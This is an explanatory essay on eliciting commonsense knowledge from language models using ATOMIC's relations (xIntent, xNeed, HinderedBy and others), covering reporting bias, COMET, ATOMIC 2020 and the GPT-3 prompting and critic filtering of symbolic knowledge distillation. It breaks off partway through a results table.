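# Eliciting a language model's commonsense knowledge with ATOMIC-style relations

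## Commonsense knowledge and how a language model is asked for it

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) defines commonsense knowledge as information that most people have and that helps them make sense of everyday situations. Common examples are that lemons are sour and that you usually have to turn the knob to open a door. Readers use this knowledge without noticing, and a program that lacks it can misread even simple stories.

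In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to write down a large body of commonsense knowledge about everyday events. The collection, also called ATOMIC, sorts the answers by nine relations, which are fixed questions about an event, such as why the person did it or how other people feel about it. Researchers have since put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers treat the answers as evidence of the common sense a model has picked up in training. Getting a model to state what it knows in this way is called elicitation.

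### What counts as common sense

Xie and Pu (2021), in *How Commonsense Knowledge Helps with Natural Language Tasks*, distinguish two broad kinds of commonsense knowledge. Naive physics concerns objects (a glass of water that falls to the floor will probably shatter and leave the floor wet), and intuitive psychology concerns people (someone who has just lost a job is probably upset). ATOMIC mostly covers intuitive psychology, which is a large part of commonsense knowledge. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), workers labelled two thirds of the 4,407 statements as social ("He yelled at me because he was angry") and the rest as physical.

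The outer boundary is harder to draw. Nearly every American adult knows that Washington is the capital of the United States, but they learned it from school or a reference book. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, call this referenced knowledge and distinguish it from common sense. When they annotated questions from two popular tests, the features that best separated the two kinds were whether a person could learn the thing from their own experience and whether it rests on mutual belief alone. By their estimate, about 27 percent of the questions in the first test, CommonsenseQA, and about 56 percent in its successor required referenced knowledge, each within about ten points. Language models of the time, including ChatGPT and Gemini-Pro, scored 4 to 7 points lower on the questions that did need common sense, so a test that mixes the two overstates the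 models' common sense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose survey prompted the work, had also described the alternative of treating the boundary as too vague to be worth drawing and studying world knowledge in general. The dispute matters less for ATOMIC than for a general quiz, because people learn things like why someone makes coffee for a colleague by living among other people, not from textbooks.

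### Why text is a poor record of the obvious

Text is the easiest source of knowledge for a machine to use, but it is unreliable for common sense because people seldom write down what their readers already know. Douglas Lenat, who led an early attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand, remarked that telling another person such facts would probably confuse or insult them. One of his examples was that you have to be awake to eat.

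In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured what they call reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". A program that extracted general claims from text found nearly a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. US motorcycles in 2006 crashed some 650 times as often per mile as aeroplanes, yet writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

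Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap to two influences on writers. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. The second is that people prefer to write about interesting subjects, such as murder rather than breathing. They also suspect that some knowledge is rarely written down at all, such as the fact that people do things for reasons, like getting food or avoiding loss. ATOMIC's questions directly target this kind of knowledge.

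Text does contain indirect evidence of commonsense facts that writers leave unstated. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. Studies of whether language models can combine such evidence have had mixed results.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested this with colours. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because people rarely remark on a banana being yellow, and a small model from 2019 ranked green first when asked for the colour of most bananas. For objects with a single typical colour, word counts picked the right one 44 percent of the time, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored above 80 percent when given a few worked examples. The models' agreement with the word counts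 did not rise with their accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that they were only repeating common word pairs. However, the test covers only one simple property, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised longer passages that state the colour outright. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says that, in general, models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still reflect the biases of their training text. It adds that people are open to the same distortion, since blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the limited information in what sighted people say.

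The newest evidence, from work on images, is less encouraging. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined the captions from which models learn to connect images with words. People who post a photograph write "at the game today!" and do not count the crowd. In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1 percent used words such as "left of" or "under" to describe the picture. On tests of counting, spatial and temporal relations, and negation, which captions tend to leave out, the open models scored on average 54 points below people, and neither more data nor a larger network closed the gap. Telling caption writers to include such details did help. The models they tested trail the current frontier, so the size of the gap may have changed. Kamath and colleagues' account of why colour is the easier case still seems to me to explain the mixed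 results.

A model that has learned the word "black" from shoes can apply it to horses, because the color looks much the same on both. "Before" is harder to transfer, because the moment before a game looks very different from the moment before an exam.

In 2018, Sap and colleagues cited reporting bias as their reason for asking people directly for commonsense knowledge instead of mining text for it.

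### Facts about things and inferences about events

A collection of this kind usually stores each statement as a triple, which consists of two items and a named relation between them. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes ConceptNet, a large public collection in which the statement that a dog has a tail becomes (dog, HasA, tail). Triples that share items form a network, or knowledge graph, with the items as nodes and the relations as labelled links. ConceptNet 5.5 has over 8 million nodes, 21 million links and a core list of 36 relations. Its material comes from volunteers, online games and existing reference works, above all the dictionary Wiktionary.

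Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English triples in a later version and found that 90 percent of them record either what category a thing belongs to or how words relate to each other. They give (mango, IsA, fruit) as an example.

An ATOMIC triple joins an event, a relation and an inference, which is the free-text answer to the relation's question. In (PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, xIntent, to be helpful), for example, xIntent is the label for the question about PersonX's motive. The format is the same as in the mango example, but the knowledge is less fixed. A mango is always a fruit, whereas PersonX may be making the coffee out of kindness or because PersonY is the boss, and a good collection allows for both. The answers are also loose phrases, so "to be helpful" and "to do PersonY a favour" count as separate entries though they mean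 much the same. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) observe in *COMET* that commonsense knowledge does not fit neatly into a scheme that links two known entities.

This difference affects what we can conclude from a model's success. Hwang and colleagues point out that early claims that language models store common sense rested largely on facts like the mango example, which writers often state in print. Motives and feelings are a harder test. Their expanded version of ATOMIC keeps the nine original relations and adds others about objects and how events unfold, for a total of 23 relations and 1.33 million triples.

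### What a model carries in its weights

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can draw on from those numbers alone. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts it with knowledge from context, such as a document that a user pastes in, and notes that models often ignore the document when the two conflict. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) isolated parametric knowledge by using "closed-book" questions, which the model answers without a source to consult. Elicitation with ATOMIC's relations is closed-book in the same sense.

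A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to answer or continue. It can contain only the question, or it can start with a few solved cases, known as few-shot examples, which show the model what sort of answer the user wants without changing its weights. In Liu and colleagues' colour test, the largest PaLM model named the typical colour of 43 percent of all objects when given only the question, and 65 percent when given five examples first. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

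Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Bosselut and colleagues fine-tuned an early GPT model on about 710,000 ATOMIC triples and called the result COMET. COMET takes an event and a relation and writes an inference, even for events that were not in its training set. Human judges rated 77.5 percent of its first-choice answers correct, compared with about 86 percent of the answers crowdworkers had written. Models of this type, called knowledge models, are still in use. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), for example, runs a version of COMET over conversations to guess what a speaker wants and feels.

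COMET's answers are weak evidence about the model it started from, however, because COMET learned much of what it outputs from the ATOMIC triples. Bosselut and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained only on ATOMIC. On a stricter count, over ten candidate answers per question, COMET scored 56 percent and the other network almost 50. Pretraining helped, but ATOMIC alone accounts for most of the score. Prompting a general model without changing its weights is therefore a better way to find out what it has learned from ordinary text.

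### The method on one event

The procedure starts with an event, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". Sap and colleagues took 24,313 such phrases from stories, books and other text collections, and replaced references to people with placeholders so that the answers would apply to anyone. A language model can also supply the events. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 ten sample events at a time and had it continue the list, collecting 165,000 new events.

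The researcher then asks one question per relation, each in a separate prompt. ATOMIC's crowdworkers answered the same questions about the coffee, and their replies are examples of good answers. They wrote that PersonX wanted to be helpful and had to put coffee in the filter beforehand. Afterwards, they wrote, PersonX adds cream and sugar and gets thanked, and PersonY is grateful. Their answers about what PersonX seemed like included "helpful" and "deferential". West and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for seven relations, with ten worked examples in each prompt, and collected ten answers for each event-relation pair. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.46 million triples.

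No answer key exists for these. A model might reply that PersonX wanted to save PersonY the trouble, which is a good motive that no crowdworker wrote down, and a program that compares wordings would mark it wrong. So people read each whole triple in plain English and judge whether it holds. Some failures are easy to spot. In one of GPT-3's triples, a man cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. People would disagree about other answers, such as "deferential."

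The acceptance rate is the share of triples that human raters judge true or likely. If raters accepted six of the seven answers about the coffee and rejected "deferential", the rate would be 86 percent. In West and colleagues' study, three raters judged each triple, and the acceptance rate was 78.5 percent for GPT-3's output and 86.8 percent for a comparable sample of human-written triples. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures are now mainly a historical baseline.

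Even if a current model does better and raters accept everything it writes about the coffee, its answers don't by themselves show what it knows. It could have produced "to be helpful" because the phrase often follows a favour in print. The questions also limit what can be learned, since none of the original nine is about where the cup is or whether the coffee is too hot to drink. And a rater who accepts an answer agrees only that it is reasonable. To find out whether people would give the same answer, someone has to ask them the same question and compare.

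## What each relation asks about an event

ATOMIC's nine relations grew out of three in *Event2Mind*, for which Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) gathered 24,716 short descriptions of events and had three crowdworkers answer questions about each one. Workers first said whether PersonX willingly causes the event. If so, they explained why by completing "Because PersonX wants to". They then wrote how PersonX typically feels afterwards and, if the event affects anyone else, how those people typically feel. For "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", they gave motives such as "to wake up" and feelings such as "alert", and saw no effect on anyone else. "It starts snowing" has no PersonX, so workers said only how people feel when it snows, such as "calm" or "cold".

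In this scheme, an intent is a person's reason for causing a voluntary event, and a reaction is the change in someone's state of mind that follows. Workers judged that PersonX willingly causes 86 percent of the events and that 26 percent of the events involve other people. They disagreed on these yes-or-no questions about half as often as they would have by answering at random. Rashkin and colleagues did not see this as a serious flaw because they expected a range of reasonable answers. For example, someone who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both.

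ATOMIC keeps the three questions from Event2Mind and adds six more. The new questions are about what people do before and after an event, what happens to them, and how others would describe PersonX.

### The nine relations

A label that starts with x concerns PersonX, and one that starts with o concerns other people, including people the event only implies. For example, "Alex calls for help" implies that someone will answer.

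The examples in the table come from Hwang and colleagues, who applied all nine relations to one event, "PersonX gives PersonY gifts". The last column comes from Sap and colleagues, who had five workers per event mark which of the crowdworkers' answers were valid.

| Kind of answer | Relation | Question | Example | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | xIntent | Why does PersonX cause the event? | to be thoughtful | 91% |
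| Mental state | xReact | How does PersonX feel after the event? | good about themselves | 95% |
| Mental state | oReact | How do others feel after the event? | appreciated | 86% |
| Event | xNeed | What does PersonX need to do before the event? | buy the presents | 82% |
| Event | xWant | What would PersonX likely want to do after the event? | hug PersonY | 91% |
| Event | xEffect | What effects does the event have on PersonX? | gets hugged | 84% |
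| Event | oWant | What would others likely want to do after the event? | open the gift | 83% |
| Event | oEffect | What effects does the event have on others? | blush | 85% |
| Persona | xAttr | How would people describe PersonX? | generous | 78% |

Some of the labels are misleading. Wanting is a state of mind, but xWant and oWant count as event relations because the answer names something the person may do next. xNeed covers whatever probably had to happen first, even if it wasn't strictly necessary. For "PersonX drinks coffee", ATOMIC includes both "to brew coffee" and "to buy coffee", although either would be enough. For "PersonX runs out of steam", one xNeed answer is "do something tiring", which nobody needs to do in the ordinary sense.

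### Causes, effects and choices

Sap and colleagues also sort the nine relations by their role in cause and effect. xIntent and xNeed are causes, and the six relations about feelings, wants and other consequences of the event are effects. Sap and colleagues call the remaining relation, xAttr, stative because it describes what PersonX is like rather than something that happens.

They then divide the relations by person, with six about the agent (PersonX) and three about everyone else. Crossing the six kinds of question with the two kinds of people would give twelve relations, so three are missing: other people's motives, preparations and attributes. Sap and colleagues left out combinations they thought unlikely to help anyone anticipate events, and they point out that usually only the agent causes an event.

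That is true of making coffee but less so of the paper's opening example, "X repels Y's attack". ATOMIC can record X's wish to protect herself and Y's wish to run away afterwards, but not why Y attacked, even though the attack led to everything else. A researcher can record Y's reason by writing a second event in which the attacker is PersonX, but ATOMIC does not link the two events.

The relations can also be divided into voluntary ones, which cover what people choose (xIntent, xNeed, xWant and oWant), and involuntary ones, which cover what happens to them (the other five). Sap and colleagues tested whether such groupings would help neural networks learn to produce inferences. They compared separate networks for each relation with versions in which related relations shared an encoder, the part of the network that processes the event. The best version had one encoder for the voluntary relations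 and another for the involuntary ones. Judges accepted 48 percent of its answers, compared with 45 percent for the separate networks, and for xIntent the figure rose from 52 to 61 percent. These networks are long obsolete and the overall gain was small, but it suggests that answers about choices have something in common that answers about consequences lack.

### How the workers' answers gave the relations their meaning

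The crowdworkers saw a question and an empty box, so in practice each relation means whatever they took its question to mean, even if a paper defines it differently.

Up to three workers answered each question about an event, giving up to four answers each. Workers were told to describe what people "typically" need or "likely" want, and were encouraged to cover different situations. Some questions do not apply to every event. For instance, "PersonX sees PersonX's house" has no consequences for anybody else. Workers therefore judged whether a question about motives, preparations or other people was relevant before answering it.

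Sap and colleagues had workers answer in free text rather than choose from a fixed list of categories, because a long list would have taken time to learn and would have limited what workers could express.

The workers' answers came to 877,108 triples, or about 36 per event. Just over 521,000 of these belong to the event relations, about 213,000 to the mental-state relations and 143,000 to xAttr. The xAttr answers are nearly all single words, and only 11,495 of them are distinct. Each distinct xAttr answer appears about twelve times on average, compared with about twice for an answer to an event relation.

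The workers who checked a sample of the answers judged 86.2 percent of them valid, ranging from 78 percent for xAttr to 95 percent for xReact. When Hwang and colleagues later had workers rate 3,000 random triples from the original ATOMIC, 91 percent of the xAttr triples passed, second only to xReact. This result does not support the idea that people agree about feelings but disagree about character. The first workers picked the valid answers from a list, while the later workers rated each triple separately and the majority of three decided. The low score for xAttr may therefore be due as much to the checking procedure as to the answers.

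Sap and colleagues split the questions into four separate tasks for workers: motives and feelings, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. An event can therefore have answers for some relations and blanks for others. One ATOMIC record on Hugging Face, for the event "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain", has three motives, three feelings for PersonX and three for other people, but nothing for the remaining six relations. Workers could not mark the xWant, xEffect or xAttr questions as irrelevant, so the blanks probably mean that nobody did those tasks for this event, rather than that the event has no effects.

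### Where the relations blur

The split into tasks also meant that workers often did not see the most easily confused questions together. Someone writing about effects did not have the question about wants on the same page, and so had no reason to keep the two apart. As a result, several boundaries between relations are less clear in the data than in the definitions.

xIntent and xWant both describe what PersonX wants, xIntent before the event and xWant after it. Someone giving a gift wants to be thoughtful beforehand and wants a hug afterwards. But many events leave a goal unfinished. For "PersonX calls the police", ATOMIC lists "to report a crime" under xIntent and "to explain everything to the police" under xWant. These are two stages of one plan, and either answer would make sense under either relation.

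A want is a motive if the event itself would satisfy it, as when someone drinks coffee to wake up. Crowdworkers did not always make this distinction. For "PersonX wins the title", they wrote that PersonX then wants to "be the best" and "dominate the competition", which sound more like reasons for having competed.

**Feelings and traits.** When asked how PersonX feels, people often describe what PersonX is like. In *Event2Mind*, a person who drops a hint feels "sly", and one who carries out a threat feels "dangerous". In the raw answers on Hugging Face, a person who serves someone else's interests feels "helpful". ATOMIC lists "helpful" under xAttr for the person who makes a colleague's coffee. But being helpful doesn't imply feeling helpful, or vice versa, since a person can help while feeling resentful.

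Rashkin and colleagues don't clearly separate feelings from traits. They suggest that Alex, who is dragging his feet at work, might feel "lazy", but the 2020 version of ATOMIC lists "lazy" as an attribute of someone who runs out of steam. It also lists "lethargic" as an attribute, though that sounds more like a passing state than a trait.

The definition of xAttr makes this somewhat less of a problem. The relation covers how other people would see PersonX based on one event, and that impression can be unfair. Hwang and colleagues give "evil" as an attribute of someone who steals a car, but an observer who knew the thief was rushing a child to hospital would probably choose another word.

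Sap and colleagues describe xReact as an emotional reaction, but the answers also include physical states such as "awake" and "tired". Workers answered the question "How does PersonX feel?", and in ordinary English those are good answers.

**Effects and next steps.** In principle, xEffect covers what happens to PersonX, and xWant covers what PersonX chooses to do. When PersonX makes the coffee, "gets thanked" is an xEffect because PersonY chooses to give the thanks. For PersonY, the same thanks would be an oWant.

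The data don't always separate the relations cleanly. For "PersonX leaves without PersonY", people wrote that PersonY will "become nervous", "look for PersonX" and "ask about PersonX". All three are listed under oEffect, but the first would fit equally well under oReact, and the last two are actions PersonY chooses. Likewise, "drinks some water" is listed as an effect of running out of steam, though it is also a choice.

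These answers better fit another reading of the two relations, in which an effect actually happens, whether or not anyone chose it, while a want may go unfulfilled. "PersonY looks for PersonX" is therefore a stronger claim than "PersonY wants to look for PersonX."

"PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" differ by one letter, but almost every answer changes. People rarely break their own arms on purpose, so the first event would normally have no motive, and PersonX is in pain. In the second event, PersonX may have meant to do it, PersonY is in pain, and a bystander might call PersonX violent.

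Before collecting inferences, Sap and colleagues therefore had three workers decide who each "Person" in an event could be, and kept the versions that at least two of them accepted. *Event2Mind* used a similar filter, which removed 8,406 of 17,806 candidates, including one in which a person punches their own lights out.

The filter makes clear who is involved in an event but not how it happened. If PersonX breaks PersonY's arm, one worker may picture a fight and another a clumsy tackle. ATOMIC then stores both "angry" and "guilty" without recording which situation each belongs to.

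### The 23 relations of the 2020 version

Hwang and colleagues call the nine original relations social-interaction relations. Of the 14 they added, seven are about physical things and living beings, and seven are about how events relate to each other. Triples about physical things start from an object or a kind of being, such as "bread", instead of an event, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee".

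| Group | Relation | Starts from | Example answer | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | xNeed | X runs out of steam | do something tiring | 128,955 |
| Social | xAttr | X runs out of steam | lethargic | 148,194 |
| Social | xEffect | X runs out of steam | drinks some water | 115,124 |
| Social | xReact | X runs out of steam | tired | 81,397 |
| Social | xWant | X runs out of steam | to get some energy | 135,360 |
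| Social | xIntent | X votes for Y | to give support | 72,677 |
| Social | oEffect | X votes for Y | receives praise | 80,166 |
| Social | oReact | X votes for Y | grateful | 67,236 |
| Social | oWant | X votes for Y | thank X | 94,548 |
| Physical | ObjectUse | bread | make French toast | 165,590 |
| Physical | AtLocation | bread | pantry | 20,221 |
| Physical | MadeUpOf | bread | dough | 3,345 |
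| Physical | HasProperty | bread | nice to eat | 5,617 |
| Physical | CapableOf | baker | coat cake with icing | 7,968 |
| Physical | Desires | baker | quality ingredients | 2,737 |
| Physical | NotDesires | baker | bad yeast | 2,838 |
| Event-centred | isAfter | X runs out of steam | X exercises in the gym | 22,453 |
| Event-centred | isBefore | X runs out of steam | X hits the showers | 23,208 |
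| Event-centred | HasSubEvent | X runs out of steam | become tired | 12,845 |
| Event-centred | HinderedBy | X runs out of steam | drinks too much coffee | 106,658 |
| Event-centred | Causes | X runs out of steam | takes a break | 376 |
| Event-centred | xReason | X runs out of steam | did not eat breakfast | 334 |
| Event-centred | isFilledBy | X watches ___ anyway | the game | 33,266 |

The collection is spread unevenly across the listed relations. Social relations account for 69 percent of the triples. ObjectUse makes up four fifths of the physical group and HinderedBy more than half of the event-centred group, while Causes and xReason together have only 710 triples.

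Most of the social triples come straight from ATOMIC, and workers wrote another 34,000 in the same way. Workers also supplied the triples for isAfter, isBefore, isFilledBy and HinderedBy, and most of those for ObjectUse. The rest come from ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues selected 172,000 of its English triples, leaving out dictionary knowledge and geographical facts, and renamed many of the relations to fit their own list. HasPrerequisite, for example, became xNeed. Workers also checked the triples for three of the ConceptNet relations one by one, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

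Hwang and colleagues put Desires and NotDesires in the physical group because these relations describe a kind of person in general. For example, a doctor wants to cure patients regardless of any particular event, whereas PersonX wants a hug because of the gift.

Several of the new relations are close to old ones:

- **xReason and xIntent** both explain why something happened. Someone may be walking because they want to go home (xIntent) or because the car has broken down (xReason).
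- **Causes and xEffect** both concern results. Causes is meant for results that do not depend on social behaviour, as when bad weather leads to a power cut. The example in the table, in which running out of steam causes someone to take a break, does not fit this description well.
- **isBefore and xEffect** both concern what comes later, but isBefore covers only the order of events. PersonX may push their luck before getting a broken nose, whether or not one led to the other.

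The relations isBefore and isAfter are easy to read backwards. They give the timing of the triple's first event relative to its second, so (X runs out of steam, isAfter, X exercises in the gym) means that the exercise came first.

These two relations are also weaker than they look because of how they were collected. Workers saw an event and wrote a three-sentence story around it, adding one sentence before and one after. The original questions were about what is typical or likely, but a story needs only a plausible sequence. For example, a story in which someone goes to the gym and then runs out of steam doesn't imply that people who run out of steam have usually been to the gym.

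### HinderedBy: what could get in the way

Most everyday inferences are defeasible, meaning that a further fact can overturn them. For example, someone who wants a cat will probably get one, unless they turn out to be allergic. HinderedBy collects facts that overturn such inferences, like the allergy.

To collect obstacles to an event, Hwang and colleagues reworded ATOMIC's events as unfulfilled wishes. For example, "X adopts a cat" became "PersonX wants to adopt a cat but can't", and workers had to give at least two reasons why. The reasons could be personal (PersonX is allergic to cats), situational (there are no pet shops nearby) or social (PersonX's landlord does not allow pets).

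The instructions also required the obstacle to be mostly or completely outside PersonX's control. Workers had to state it as a fact, so "PersonX is sick" was acceptable but "PersonX could be sick" was not. They could not use death as a reason because it would prevent every goal equally. A worker who could not imagine anything stopping PersonX or who thought the goal made no sense could say so.

The method works well for goals such as adopting a cat or flying to Florida, but many ATOMIC events are not goals. Few people want to run out of steam, for example, yet the collection includes "drinks too much coffee" as a hindrance to it. That answer makes sense only if "hindered" means "prevented". Also, how much coffee people drink is usually within their control. HinderedBy therefore contains both obstacles to what someone wants and conditions that would stop something from happening to them.

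New information can also rule out a hindrance. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot write stories because they cannot read. This is a reasonable guess until we learn that the person has written stories before.

### ObjectUse: what things are for

The workers who supplied ObjectUse also began with events. They decided whether PersonX needs any objects during an event, then listed two to four of them and what each was for. They answered the same questions about other people in the event. For "PersonX eats popcorn", one object was a popcorn bucket, used to hold popcorn or store things. Workers could not use objects or verbs already in the event.

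In a second round, workers saw only the object and had to think of an unusual but feasible use for it. One suggested wearing the popcorn bucket as a hat, perhaps to a costume party. ObjectUse also covers intangible things, as in a triple where the object is "common sense" and its use is to "prevent mistakes".

A triple records the object and its use but not the event that prompted them. It also doesn't mark whether the use is ordinary or inventive, which affected the relation's scores. Raters accepted 82 percent of the ObjectUse triples, compared with 96 percent of those for UsedFor, the nearest relation in ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gap to the unusual uses. Workers wrote down things a person could do with an object such as a popcorn bucket, but raters judged whether people were likely to do them, and some raters rejected the unusual uses as far-fetched.

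## How a relation is turned into a prompt

A label such as xNeed gives a language model little information by itself, so the researcher has to put the relation into ordinary words, which researchers call its verbalization. West and colleagues' work with GPT-3 is a good example of the whole procedure because they published their prompts, sampling settings, costs and ratings. GPT-3's scores are out of date, but later researchers have faced most of the same choices.

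The GPT-3 models used here were built to continue whatever text they received, not to follow instructions. A prompt therefore had to be an unfinished document whose natural continuation was the answer.

West and colleagues wanted the answers as training material for a smaller model. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". In the standard version, training reduces the cross-entropy between the two:

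H(P_t, P_s) = −Σ P_t(y) log P_s(y)

Here P_t(y) and P_s(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to an output y, and the sum runs over every possible output. This sum can be computed directly when the output is one of a few labels, but not when it can be any string of text. The quantity is also the average of −log P_s(y) over outputs drawn at random from the teacher, so West and colleagues had GPT-3 write a large number of triples and trained the student on them. People can also read the triples and throw out the bad ones.

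### Generating the events

West and colleagues first picked 100 events from the 2020 version of ATOMIC, avoiding ones with mistakes in grammar or logic and ones that resembled each other. For each batch, they put ten of these events, drawn at random, in a numbered list and left the eleventh entry blank. One printed list includes looking at flowers, overcoming evil with good and unloading an atomic bomb. The prompt contained no instruction. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, then filled in the blank. Drawing new examples for each batch kept the model from always continuing the same list, and it produced 165,000 different events.

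At this stage, an event only has to resemble the others to pass. "PersonX has a fire in the bath" passed, and the next step was to generate needs, feelings and effects for it.

### The xNeed prompt on one event

Suppose the event is "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". The xNeed prompt opens with a task description, in this case the question of what needs to be true for the event to take place. Ten numbered examples follow. In one of them X goes jogging, and the next line reads "Prerequisites: For this to happen, X needed to wear running shoes". The last entry gives the new event and breaks off partway through the line:

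> Event 11: Alex makes Chris's coffee. Prerequisites: For this to happen,

The ten preceding entries continue with a name and "needed to", so GPT-3 will very probably continue this one the same way. If it writes "Alex needed to put coffee in the filter", the researcher removes "Alex needed to", changes the names back to PersonX and PersonY, and stores the triple (PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, xNeed, put coffee in the filter).

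The prompts use names because West and colleagues got better answers with them than with "X". They don't explain why, but ordinary text seldom calls people "X". They also found that it helped to number the examples and to word the sentence so that it implies the relation. In the xNeed prompt, for example, "for this to happen" implies that the answer comes before the event, and "needed to" implies that it is an action.

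The examples in the prompt convey the loose sense of "need" found in ATOMIC. In one, running shoes are a requirement for jogging, though people can jog without them. A second version of the prompt, in the paper's appendix, includes "Before Hunter watches Netflix, Hunter has to turn on the TV", though people can also watch Netflix on a laptop.

### Seven relations, seven wordings

West and colleagues wrote prompts for HinderedBy and the six relations about PersonX, which they describe as the causal ones. They left out the three relations about other people, including the one that would cover PersonY's gratitude for the coffee. The table shows the versions from the appendix, which all end with the same event, "Alex makes Chris wait".

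| Relation | Task description | One of the examples | Where the prompt breaks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNeed | what people need for certain situations | Lindsay gets a job offer: has to apply | Alex has |
| xIntent | describe the intent | Jamie works all night: to meet a deadline | Alex intends |
| xWant | what do people want in each situation? | Devin mows the lawn: to take a shower | Alex wants |
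| xEffect | what do situations make people do? | Jamie lifts weights: has sore muscles | As a result, Alex |
| xReact | how do people feel in each situation? | Sydney comes home late: tired | Alex feels |
| xAttr | how are people seen in each situation? | Jamie moves to another city: adventurous | Alex is seen as |
| HinderedBy | what can hinder each situation? | Sydney eats peanut butter: is allergic to peanuts | This is hindered if |

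These wordings keep several of the ambiguities in ATOMIC's relations. For instance, the xWant prompt has no word meaning "after", and only the examples suggest that the wish follows the event. Wanting a shower after mowing the lawn fits this reading well, but the example of Lindsay, who works as a cashier and wants to find a better job, does not, because her wish is hardly a next step.

The task description for xEffect is about what people do, but in one example Jamie gets sore muscles, which is not an action. In another, Devin dates someone new after a divorce, which is a choice. In the xReact prompt, Hunter shaves Avery's hair and feels "helpful", which mixes a trait with a feeling, as ATOMIC's own answers do. GPT-3 was given no other definition of the relations, so its answers are unlikely to separate them more clearly than the prompts did.

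### Sampling, yield and cost

West and colleagues switched to Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, to generate the inferences because running the largest version about 12 million times would have cost too much. Their acceptance rates are therefore for a model that was not the best available even at the time.

The model generates answers using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. It picks each word at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent, favoring likelier words and excluding very unlikely ones. Two penalties of 0.5 discourage repetition. One applies to any word the model has already used, and the other grows each time the word is repeated. These settings produce varied answers rather than a single best guess, which suits questions with several plausible answers, such as why someone makes coffee for a colleague.

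GPT-3 generated about 11.6 million inferences. After clean-up, 6.46 million triples remained, or between five and six different answers per question.

West and colleagues concluded that this collection was more diverse than the human-written one. It has many more distinct answers for five of the seven relations. For xNeed, it has about 231,000, compared with 64,000 from people. But it has fewer for xReact, the relation about feelings. GPT-3's million or so xReact triples use only about 2,000 distinct answers, so each appears some 500 times on average. The human-written collection has about 12,000 distinct answers in 62,000 xReact triples. People also gave more distinct answers than GPT-3 for xAttr, in far fewer triples.

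A count of distinct answers includes both "to be helpful" and "to be very helpful", so West and colleagues also removed answers that shared too many words with others to the same question. This left about 68 percent of GPT-3's triples and more than 90 percent of the human-written ones. GPT-3's triples were more repetitive, but its collection was so much larger that 4.38 million remained, compared with 560,000 in the human collection.

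West and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, one on each collection. The copy trained on GPT-3's triples predicted the human-written ones fairly well, but the copy trained on human triples predicted GPT-3's very poorly. They take this to mean that GPT-3's collection contains much that the human one lacks. That is probably part of the explanation, but nonsense is also hard to predict, and raters had rejected almost a fifth of GPT-3's triples.

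West and colleagues put the cost of GPT-3's triples at about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent each. They estimated that crowdworkers would have cost about $40,000 for a tenth as many, or six cents each.

### The critic

To filter out the bad triples, West and colleagues collected one human rating for each of 10,000 randomly chosen triples. They trained a classifier, which they call the critic, on 8,000 of the ratings and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The critic was a version of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019. It worked best when first trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other, probably because judging whether an inference fits an event is a similar task.

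They also tried filtering triples by the probability GPT-3 assigns to them, which requires no human ratings. This did much worse than the critic. Evidently a triple can be likely as text without being a good inference.

West and colleagues describe the critic and GPT-3 together as a single, more careful teacher:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x | p) · A(x)

In this formula, x is a triple, P_L(x | p) is the probability that GPT-3 produces it from the prompt p, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose GPT-3 has three possible answers about the coffee, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic rejects the second. Its probability falls to zero, and the other two rise in proportion to about 0.71 and 0.29. Because the critic only removes answers, it cannot supply a good one that GPT-3 never generated.

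The critic gives each triple a confidence score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. West and colleagues tried several cut-offs and had people rate a sample of the remaining triples.

| Collection | Triples | Acceptance rate | Sufficiently different triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.56 million |
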